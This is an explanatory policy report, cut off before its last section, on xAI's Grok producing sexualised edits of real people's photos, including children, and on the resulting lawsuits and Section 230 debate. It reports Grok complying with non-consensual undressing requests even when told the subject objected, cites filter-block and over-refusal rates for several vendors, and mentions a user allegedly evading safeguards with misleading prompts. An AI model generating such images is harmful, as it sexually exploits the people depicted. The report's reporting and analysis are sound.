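# Who Is Liable When an AI Image Tool Is Misused: The Policy Debate After the Grok Scandal

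## What Grok's image editor did, and how its limits compared with those of other companies

Grok is an AI chatbot and image generator developed by xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023. It runs inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, to show them in underwear, bikinis or sexual poses. Using AI to make a real person in a photo appear undressed or nearly so is called nudification. By one estimate, about three million sexualised images appeared on X in eleven days, though nobody knows how many showed real people who had not agreed. Governments opened investigations, victims sued, and a debate began over who should be held responsible for such pictures: the developer that builds and runs the model, the platform on which the pictures appear, or the user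 who types the request.

In the Grok case, the developer and the platform belong to the same corporate group. X Corp. runs the social network and xAI runs the model. Both have been under one holding company since March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought that holding company in February 2026. xAI later took the name SpaceXAI.

### From a photo to a public post

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a set of findings under the country's privacy law, describes three ways people could use Grok. xAI operated an account on X, @Grok, which anyone could address in a public thread. X Corp. provided a private chat window on X. xAI also ran a separate app and website. Only the @Grok account showed its results publicly by default; pictures from the other two stayed private unless the user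 shared them.

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo on X, which hosts it. Nobody has done anything wrong yet. A stranger then replies, tagging @Grok and asking it to change her clothing. This user chooses both the target and the alteration. X carries his reply to xAI's account. xAI, the developer, runs the request through its filters, and if they don't block it, its model generates a new picture that keeps the woman's face. Grok Imagine, the model in use since July 2025, was better at keeping faces than its predecessor. xAI's account then posts the picture beneath the original, where the woman and her followers can see it. X stores and displays the picture, and decides whether to remove it if somebody complains.

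The stranger in this example is typical. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replied to someone else's post. These figures cover mentions of every kind, but at least a quarter were requests for images.

On 23 and 24 December, xAI added a second way to edit images, an "Edit Image" button on pictures on X, including other people's. The button sent users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X. Users who posted the result published it themselves, whereas with the first method an account belonging to xAI published it. This difference is relevant to Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post.

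X Corp. and xAI told the Commissioner that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. They argued that the person who enters the request is the one who collects and uses the victim's photo, and that @Grok is in many ways like any other account on X. The comparison is weak because an ordinary account's owner decides what it posts, and @Grok's owner is xAI. The Commissioner rejected the whole argument because, although users supply the photo and the words, the companies built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

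### December and January

Grok could edit photos in public threads from about April 2025, long before the button arrived. According to Digital Camera World, a press investigation in May 2025 found it undressing women in its replies, and it then began to refuse such requests. It did not refuse them reliably. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites a person who worked on the image generator and often saw requests to undress someone from that spring onwards. This person estimated that Grok carried out about 90% of them. The investigation also reports that safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

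The company therefore had notice before the December launch and again within days of it. Both companies say they learned of the new wave on 28 December and began to investigate. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and a similar joke image of a rocket. In the nine days from that date Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The surge began the day Musk joined in, but his posts were probably not the only cause, because the button was a week old and the trend was already spreading.

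In its first official response, on 3 January, X threatened users with suspension and legal consequences but announced no change to Grok itself, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) On 8 January, or 9 January in most press reports, X limited image-making through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. Critics said X had merely put a price on the abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January; both restored access within weeks.

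X made its larger retreat on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported X's announcement that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, paying or not. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Musk said the adult setting should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States, roughly what an R-rated film may show. He added that Grok would refuse anything illegal under the law of the country or state concerned, and that if hostile users tricked Grok into doing something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately.

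The restrictions had a large effect on X. Bouchaud had found people in minimal attire in about half of Grok's images at the turn of the year, but AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share was below 10% by 13 and 14 January. On the app and website, the same researchers could still obtain far more explicit pictures than on X, including full nudity. The Privacy Commissioner also thought the response was slow, because more than ten days passed between the start of the companies' crisis protocol and the first technical measures.

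### What the counts measured

The figure of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to sort them. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which scales up to three million images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 when scaled up. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of perhaps 19,000 to 28,000.

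The estimate of three million depends heavily on how CCDH defined a sexualised image, and sampling error barely affects it. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, but also of people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, so an adult in an ordinary swimsuit counts. The researchers did not look at the requests or the original photos, so, as Newswav noted, they could not tell whether Grok had edited a real photo or invented a person, whether the original was already revealing, or whether the subject had agreed. Some adult-content creators were asking for such pictures of themselves. The number of victims could therefore be much smaller than the number of images.

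The 23,000 figure covers sexualised images of people who looked clearly under 18, but not all of them may be CSAM, which is a legal category with its own tests. Whether a generated picture of a child in a bikini meets those tests depends on the picture and the country. CCDH did not sort its sample by legal status, and its staff took steps to avoid viewing material that might qualify as CSAM. The sample does show that the public account of a major company's product made sexualised pictures of children, and that 29% of those CCDH found were still accessible on X on 15 January.

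Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all posts, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. CCDH's total is much higher, but it includes men and children, and its figure for women alone was just under two million. The two teams used different methods and reached similar figures for women, so the order of magnitude is fairly reliable.

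Besides the 50,000 posts, Bouchaud examined a separate set of 20,000 images made for about 8,500 users. He classified them with Google's Gemini model, whose labels matched a hand check of 100 images. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 2% showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger. That 2% includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and images with nothing sexual in them. A manual search of this group found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the full set. CCDH's rate was about 0.5%, but most of Bouchaud's images predate the peak and the criteria differ, so the gap doesn't show that either rate is wrong. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, from which Bouchaud infers that most of the people shown were ordinary users or minor influencers.

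X Corp. and xAI have better data than any outsider because the requests and original photos pass through their systems, but they gave the Privacy Commissioner little of it. X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. It also said that its measures had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but gave no starting figure. xAI said that it could not reliably break down the harmful images from its app and website.

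### Written rules and working safeguards

xAI's written rules looked much like those of other companies. Its acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner". But Grok Imagine came with a "spicy mode" for adult content, and Musk pitched the chatbot as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). It seems too simple to blame spicy mode for the whole episode, as press accounts often do, because the Privacy Commissioner traced the trouble mainly to the public @Grok account, and a company can permit erotic pictures of invented adults while blocking edits that undress real people.

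The safeguards behind the policy were weak. xAI told the Commissioner that it used filters on requests and outputs, some of which looked for particular words, and lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Fingerprint lists detect copies of known images, so they don't catch newly generated ones. In its privacy assessment, xAI rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. It never assessed the @Grok account separately, reasoning that the account was just another way to reach existing functions, although this one, unlike the others, published the results to everyone in the thread.

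Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The number comes from two unnamed people and is limited evidence about image safety, because that team's job was to prevent major harms such as the building of cyberweapons, and X had its own safety staff. X's staff found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact with their concerns, and three senior people responsible for safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, just before the launch. These facts may be more telling than the team's size.

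Other large developers had mostly started with tighter limits. OpenAI released its video tool Sora 2 in 2025 with restrictions on uploading images of realistic people and stricter thresholds for anything involving minors, according to the company's safety document. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a 2026 image model, describes several layers of safeguards. One check can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded photo together for signs of a malicious edit, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also prohibits sexual deepfakes of real people.

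Reuters tested these differences directly after X had announced its restrictions. Nine reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, with invented stories in which the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical request. The samples are small and the reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. The results are also hard to reconcile with the companies' account that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards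 in the December wave, because Grok made the pictures even when reporters told it outright that the subject objected.

Rival tools can also be misused. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,940 combinations of image and instruction on editing systems from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, but not on Grok. Google's Gemini blocked 87.1% of the edits with harmful intent, and OpenAI's system blocked 81.6%. These rates cover eleven kinds of harm, from hate to spam, and come from older model versions. They also count a request as allowed even if the resulting picture was harmless, so they should not be read as success rates for nudification. Both systems' blocking depended mostly on the wording of the request. When the uploaded image was itself unsafe and the instruction neutral, Gemini blocked only 24.2% of requests and OpenAI's system 22.4%, although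 both blocked sexual images more often than other unsafe images.

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on a test set it wrote to provoke forbidden sexual images. By the company's own figures, such an image reached the user in 0.52% of attempts on the main version and 1.04% on the lighter version, compared with 2.07% on the previous model. Filters blocked 89.1% of attempts on the main version, and only 10.4% ended in a harmless picture, so the product would be very different if a developer removed the filters.

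Alibaba's Qwen is already close to that product. All three providers prohibit unsafe sexual images, but Alibaba's hosted editor blocked only 7.2% of harmful edits, and the version that anyone can download blocked none. A person with some skill and equipment could therefore nudify a photo without Grok, though Grok removed the effort and supplied an audience. Specialised sites had also existed for years. One of the largest, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

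The gap between Grok's limits and those of other companies persisted after news coverage declined. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a reporter for The Verge later found that Grok still readily undressed photos of men for free. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had since improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and closed the app's main image tool to non-paying users. In June 2026, the Commissioner found that the companies had not shown that these safeguards worked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports a test in which Gemini also gave mixed results, rejecting one request about a celebrity and fulfilling another.

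### The case for fewer refusals

Musk defends a permissive tool on legal grounds. He argues that adults may make and look at erotic pictures of imaginary adults, and that a company that forbids more than the law does is imposing its own taste. A former employee cited by The Decoder says that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Yang and colleagues found that strict filters also block harmless edits. Gemini blocked 14.0% of them and OpenAI's system 11.5%, and each refused about a fifth of the requests to obscure or anonymise something in an unsafe image, the kind of edit a safety-minded company should want. The harmless edits that were blocked mainly involved pictures near a sensitive subject. On a control set of everyday photos, Gemini's rate dropped to 3.6%.

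The Privacy Commissioner accepted that the companies had a genuine business interest in an image editor, but found that this interest did not cover sexual pictures of identifiable people made without their consent. The Commissioner concluded that putting safeguards in place before the launch could probably have prevented those pictures at comparable cost and still left users with a working editor. Rival companies' products, though imperfect, support that finding.

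"Whatever is legal" is also a hard rule for software to follow. What is legal varies by place, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make revealing images of real people in the Grok app after the January announcement. Where the law depends on consent, applying the rule requires knowing whether the person in the photo agreed, and neither company had any process for finding out. The Commissioner conceded that checking consent on a general-purpose network may be impractical. A developer that cannot check consent can still refuse to sexualise any photo of a real person. That rule would still allow images of the imaginary adults Musk mentioned, and it is close to the one X announced for the @Grok account on 14 January, two weeks into the flood of images.

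## Victims' lawsuits against xAI and the limits of Section 230

In the United States, a victim seeking damages from xAI over one of these images has to overcome a Section 230 defense. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when a typical dispute concerned a message board whose owner had never read the offending message, and it has since ended many lawsuits early. Whether it covers images generated by a company's own software is an open question. As of 6 December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on that question in a case about Grok's images.

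### One picture under Section 230

Section 230 protects a company when three conditions hold. The company must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which includes almost any website or app. The claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of information. And that information must come from "another information content provider". A provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. One picture can therefore have two providers, and a company that helped create it gets no protection for it.

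In the earlier example of the woman whose holiday photo a stranger had Grok alter, xAI generated the new picture and X Corp. hosted it. Section 230 may treat generating the picture differently from hosting it.

xAI runs an online service, so nobody is likely to dispute that point. It is harder to describe a claim about generating a picture as a claim about publishing one. Had the stranger used Grok's private app and kept the result to himself, nobody would have published anything, yet the woman could still object that the picture existed. xAI's biggest difficulty is where the picture came from. The woman supplied a photo of herself in ordinary clothes and the stranger supplied a few words, but xAI's model drew the part that makes the picture sexual.

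X Corp. is in a better position as host. Section 230 was written for complaints about publishing decisions, such as leaving the picture up for three days. X Corp. can also argue that the picture came from xAI, which is legally a separate company, or from the stranger. A victim might reply that xAI is not really "another" content provider, because the two companies have one owner and run one product together. The @Grok account is harder to defend because xAI used it to publish a picture that its own model had made.

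Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so prosecutors could charge either company over CSAM if they could prove the necessary knowledge. A Justice Department spokesperson promised in Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* to "aggressively prosecute any producer or possessor of CSAM". This exception does little for victims, because appeals courts have generally read it to cover prosecutions and not private suits based on criminal statutes. A separate exception, added in 2018, allows some civil sex-trafficking claims, but in California's federal courts a plaintiff who relies on it must show that the company itself broke the trafficking law.

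### Whether Grok helped to create it

The leading test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in California. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, choosing from set answers, and housing groups sued it for discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for those answers, because it had helped to develop them by requiring them, but did protect it for what users wrote in a blank comment box. Under this test, a site loses protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal, but not if it only supplies a neutral tool that some users misuse.

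The judges also gave an example that fits image editing fairly well. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps Section 230 protection, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork, because that edit turns a harmless message into a libel. Grok's edit likewise turned a harmless photo into a sexual one. The comparison is imperfect because the stranger asked Grok for the bikini, while nobody asked the editor to delete the word.

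Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, said in Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass* that "AI chatbots are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate". A legislator's view thirty years later doesn't bind a court, but the statute's words "in part" support him. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who drafted the first model law against non-consensual intimate images, argues in The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm* that a company loses Section 230's protection if it contributes to the content at all, and that Grok easily meets that test. The Ninth Circuit's test is stricter because it requires a material contribution, but Grok probably meets it too.

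In *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), a class action over CSAM, lawyers for three Tennessee teenagers argue that the generated image is "the model's own creation" because the user writes the prompt but controls none of the steps that produce the picture. A typical image model starts from visual static and refines it step by step into a picture.

Musk took the other side when he warned on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". On this view, asking Grok for a picture is much like uploading one. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises an argument by Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, that Section 230 protects generative AI companies. He finds that courts have consistently resolved doubtful cases in favour of immunity. He argues that the statute's language covers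 generative AI services because they are interactive computer services and their outputs stem from what users put in. But he calls this result overbroad and harmful, and would give the protection only to companies that take steps to prevent harm.

Applied to the holiday photo, the best version of his argument would be roughly that the stranger chose both the woman and the bikini, and the same image editor would have given her a hat if the stranger had asked for one. On this view, everything wrongful about the picture was the stranger's idea, and nobody sues the maker of Photoshop when someone doctors a photo with it.

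But the woman is suing over the picture, which would not exist if Grok had refused the stranger's request. The request alone was just an unpleasant reply to her post. Someone using traditional photo software has to find or paint the body himself, whereas Grok made it for the stranger. Grok also sometimes went further than its users asked. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), the other main class action, cites a reporter who asked for pictures of Taylor Swift in August 2025 without requesting nudity and received topless videos. It is hard to see how the reporter was the only source of those videos.

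The argument that an AI system is a neutral tool is more plausible for a chatbot that repeats a user's own claims than for an image editor. Graham Ryan, a legal practitioner whose work The Regulatory Review covers, predicts that courts will deny Section 230 protection where generative AI materially contributes to the content. Holding xAI responsible wouldn't excuse the person who used the tool to make the image. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that everyone involved can be liable at once.

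### Ashley St. Clair and the defective-product claim

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok altered a photo of her fully dressed at 14 to show her in a bikini, and made sexualised pictures of her as an adult, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. She also alleges that Grok promised to stop and then produced many more images, while X cut off her account's earnings, according to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*.

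Her central theory is that Grok is a defective product. A design-defect claim concerns how a company built its product. If the defect is that Grok had no working check on sexual edits of real people, then xAI broke its duty when it released the editor, whatever anyone published later. This way around the publisher condition has worked before. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash to bring a design claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed.

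The product theory doesn't always work. St. Clair's law firm, C.A. Goldberg, represented a man whose former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and the federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that Section 230 barred his product claims. The harm in that case came from profiles that another user had written. St. Clair's version of the theory is stronger because xAI's model made the pictures of her, which is much the same reason that Franks gives. Calling Grok a product helps, but a court will probably still consider who made the content.

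xAI's main response so far has been about where the case belongs. It had the suit moved to federal court, and it sued St. Clair in Texas for breaking X's terms of service by going to court in New York. X changed those terms in 2024 to send federal lawsuits to the Northern District of Texas, although its headquarters are in the Western District. Fortune notes that Republican presidents appointed 10 of the northern district's 11 active judges. The judge in xAI's suit is Reed O'Connor, who has owned stock in Musk's car company, Tesla. In a filing covered by Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), St. Clair called the suit "jurisdictional bullying" and asked O'Connor to dismiss it. xAI urged him in August to keep it alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

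The New York judge mostly sided with xAI on this point, denying St. Clair's request for immediate relief in January and later ordering the case moved to Texas. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported that by early July the judge had also refused to delay the move while St. Clair petitioned the appeals court. The location could affect the Section 230 question as well as convenience, because *Roommates.com* doesn't bind judges in Texas.

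### The class actions in California

Jane Doe, a South Carolina woman, posted a clothed photo of herself on X on 2 January and found the next morning that Grok had posted an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini. She says X at first refused to remove the picture and took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She also says she lost about five hours of unpaid work. On 23 January she sued for a proposed class of everyone in the country whom Grok had shown in sexualised or revealing deepfakes without their consent. Her original complaint names two xAI companies but not X Corp., so it mostly avoids the question of liability for hosting the image.

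Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, counts eleven legal claims, from negligence to defamation. In the design-defect claim, Doe's lawyers separate making a picture from posting it. They fault Grok for lacking safeguards on consent, for generating the pictures, for publishing them, and for being unable to delete its own posts when the person shown asked. The alleged faults in generating pictures are the most likely to survive a Section 230 defence because they are the furthest from publishing. The missing delete function is the most vulnerable to that defence because removing posts is a normal part of publishing, although here the posts were Grok's own.

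A court can accept some of these theories and reject others. When Meta, Google, TikTok's owner and Snap were sued over harm to young users, they argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the entire complaint. In *ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part*, a California federal judge agreed only in part.

By the summer, the Doe suit had four plaintiffs, described in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. One is a New Jersey man who had posted a shirtless photo. Another, South Carolina Roe, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual pictures of her as a minor. Those pictures never appeared on X, and nobody claims she had an X account. So her claim concerns only the generation of the images, and it's difficult to see how X's terms could bind her.

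xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to send the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that the three X users had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about the new terms and had kept using their accounts, and that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause. The plaintiffs replied that xAI had not shown what each of them saw or agreed to. In a separate privacy suit against xAI, according to PPC Land, another California judge refused to enforce Grok's own terms because the user "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of them. On 28 September the court refused both to transfer the Doe suit and to pause it, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. xAI must now defend it in California, but the decision was about place and timing and didn't settle any question of liability.

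The Tennessee teenagers filed their suit in the same court in March. In July, two more plaintiffs joined, and the lawyers added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. One of the new plaintiffs, a Wyoming woman in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from a single photo of her at about age 11. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports her claim that xAI sent one tip about her to the national clearinghouse for such reports, without the abusive images, and didn't give investigators his IP address despite repeated requests. Section 230 seems a weak defense against the claim about the IP address, since withholding information from investigators isn't publishing.

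The claims against Stability AI concern the three original plaintiffs, whose lawyers say the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on the company's tools. Stability AI releases its models for others to download and run, so it usually doesn't see the requests, and users can remove its restrictions. It might have trouble showing that releasing a model file makes it an interactive computer service under Section 230. The plaintiffs' firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that the company dropped stronger protections against CSAM after they made one version unpopular. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong".

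Another proposed class action followed in August. The plaintiff alleges that xAI trains Grok on the model's own abusive outputs, including CSAM, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiff can prove this untested allegation, xAI will find it harder to call Grok a neutral tool, because xAI, not its users, chooses the training data.

### Two rulings from outside the Grok cases

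On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. The distinction mainly affects when a defendant can appeal. Immunity from suit is a right to avoid the litigation itself, so a defendant who claims it can usually appeal as soon as a judge rejects the argument. A defendant with an ordinary defence generally has to hand over documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before it can appeal. A judge can still dismiss a case early under Section 230, or allow an early appeal on an important question, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did in litigation over casino-style games in app stores. But if xAI raises Section 230 in California and the trial judge rejects the defence, the plaintiffs may well see its internal records on safeguards before any appeals court considers the question.

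The other ruling, from July, concerns text. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault. Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed, writing that it opened "a new frontier for defamation law" but that ordinary defamation precedents decided it at this stage. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) doesn't mention Section 230, so the ruling is weak evidence about the immunity that law provides. It does show that a court can let a claim over a chatbot's output proceed under existing law.

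### What victims would still have to prove

Even if the plaintiffs defeat xAI's Section 230 defence, they must still prove their claims. Baldocchi explains that a New York plaintiff alleging a design defect must show that the product was not reasonably safe and that its design was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury also weighs the product's usefulness against its risks. Rivals' safeguards are good evidence that a safer editor was feasible. xAI will probably argue that the user caused the harm, and may also argue that software isn't legally a product. The Tennessee plaintiffs may also have to show which company's model made each picture, because they also accuse xAI of licensing Grok to other companies' apps.

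The other claims also face difficulties. Franks points out that privacy law fits real intimate images better than invented ones, because an invented picture doesn't reveal anything true. Defamation law covers falsehoods, but a viewer who has just read the request above Grok's reply may not think the picture is real. Doe stresses that her picture had no label. A bikini picture may fall outside the legal definition of CSAM, though the pictures the Wyoming plaintiff describes almost certainly fall within it. xAI will presumably dispute that it knew about those pictures.

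California's right-of-publicity law sets minimum damages of $750 per person, which would be a large sum across a large class. But Doe has to show that xAI used people's likenesses to advertise or sell Grok, and as evidence she points to its decision to limit image-making to subscribers. For class members to recover together, the judge must also find that their claims have enough in common, although the pictures differ and some people may have consented.

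Congress could make some of these lawsuits easier. The Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes individuals who publish nonconsensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove them on request, but it gives victims no damages. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed unanimously on 13 January 2026 and sent to the House, would let victims collect $150,000 to $250,000 from individuals who knowingly produce or distribute sexually explicit forgeries. It seems more useful for suing the users who create the images than for suing xAI.

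The proposed Deepfake Liability Act would make a platform's Section 230 protection depend on reasonable efforts to deal with sexualised deepfakes, an idea close to Shaheen's. Its sponsor, Representative Jake Auchincloss, told Axios that it would make hosting them "a board-level problem" for Musk and for Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The bill would probably mainly affect X Corp. as a host, the role in which Section 230 now protects it most. If Wyden and Franks are right, victims don't need a new law to sue xAI for generating the pictures.

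## Punishing the user or banning the tool: xAI's suit against a user and Minnesota's law

While victims were suing xAI, the company sued one of its users. On 14 July 2026 it filed a complaint in a Texas federal court against Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, some of them CSAM. Thirteen days later it sued to block a Minnesota law that penalises the companies whose tools make such images, rather than the people who ask for them. The law took effect on 1 August, and a federal appeals court put it on hold on 2 October.

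### The suit against Terry Harwood

Maruf reported for CNN that South Carolina authorities had arrested Harwood and three other men earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, writes that the suit is apparently the first an AI company has brought against a user over what the company's own system produced. xAI wants unspecified damages and a permanent court order against Harwood. The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor, who is also hearing xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair.

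xAI is suing Harwood for breach of contract, alleging that Harwood broke its terms by making explicit images of people without their consent and by making CSAM. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes the rules xAI relies on, which forbid violating a person's privacy or right of publicity, undressing real people, depicting them pornographically and sexualising children.

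xAI also wants Harwood to pay if the people in his pictures sue the company. It relies on an indemnification clause, a contract term by which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. The clause covers claims "arising out of or in any way related to" a person's use of Grok, including lawyers' fees. Suppose one of the people in the pictures sued xAI and won $1 million. xAI would owe her the money and could then demand the same sum, plus its legal costs, from Harwood. The clause wouldn't reduce what xAI owed her, because it only divides the cost between the company and its user.

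xAI would probably bear most of that cost anyway, since few individuals could pay such a judgment. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits, including those over Grok's images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Techdirt found no sign that anyone in Harwood's pictures had sued xAI, so the company may not yet have any such costs to pass on.

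Harwood could also argue that he never agreed to the clause. The California judge who refused in August to enforce Grok's terms in a privacy suit found that neither the sign-up screens nor the chat screens gave users adequate notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling doesn't bind O'Connor, and Harwood may have seen different screens. But xAI's whole case against him depends on a contract, so the same finding in Texas would undermine its damages claim as well as its indemnity claim.

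The clause's wording is another difficulty. Under Texas law, a company that wants someone else to pay for its own negligence must say so expressly and conspicuously in the contract. xAI calls its clause "clear and conspicuous", but the passage it quotes doesn't mention xAI's negligence. If Texas law governs, the clause may fail in the cases that worry xAI most, where victims accuse the company itself of releasing an unsafe editor. The court may never reach these questions, because Harwood faces criminal charges and has good reason to say little in a civil case. If he doesn't defend the suit, xAI could win by default.

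### How far user responsibility goes

xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and says Harwood "designed misleading prompts" to get past its safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. If that is true, he knew what he was making, chose whom to harm and worked to defeat the limits on the product, while xAI knew nothing about him. The law normally reserves its harshest penalties for people who intend harm. The prospect of prison may also deter people whom a refusal from Grok would only send to another editor, including the downloadable ones that block nothing. And most uses of an image editor are harmless. A company that had to pay for every misuse would probably block many of them too.

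Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be held responsible for what users do. But he objects to this suit because the complaint leaves out that xAI built the feature and that Musk promoted it. When Grok put Musk's head on a picture of a man in a bikini, Musk replied "perfect". Masnick's objection doesn't help Harwood much, since a user can be guilty even if the company was careless. But it weakens the inference xAI wants courts to draw, that the company isn't responsible if the user is guilty. xAI will also have to show what safeguards Harwood bypassed. In the Reuters tests in January, Grok made sexualised pictures for reporters who said outright that the subject hadn't consented.

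To show that it polices its users, xAI says in the complaint, as quoted by Techdirt, that it had already suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and had sent 73,604 reports of suspected CSAM to the US clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It credits this work with at least 244 arrests. These figures show that xAI detects a good deal of abuse and that some of its reports help the police, but not what share of the abuse it catches, because nobody outside the company knows how many forbidden images Grok made.

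The figures amount to about one arrest for every 300 reports, but that ratio isn't a success rate, because one person can generate many reports, investigations take months, and some users live where American police can't arrest them. Federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM once they know about it, so the reporting isn't purely voluntary. The totals also don't show whether the reports were useful. The Wyoming plaintiff in the California class action alleges that xAI's tip about her left out the abusive images. And because the clearinghouse handles crimes against children, the reports contain almost no information about adult victims.

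Many of those adults have nobody to sue. Minnesota's lawyers cite testimony to legislators from RAINN, which runs a national sexual assault hotline, that more than half of victims don't know who made the images of them. Suing users can't be the only remedy for these victims, even if the case against Harwood is strong.

### What Congress asks of users and platforms

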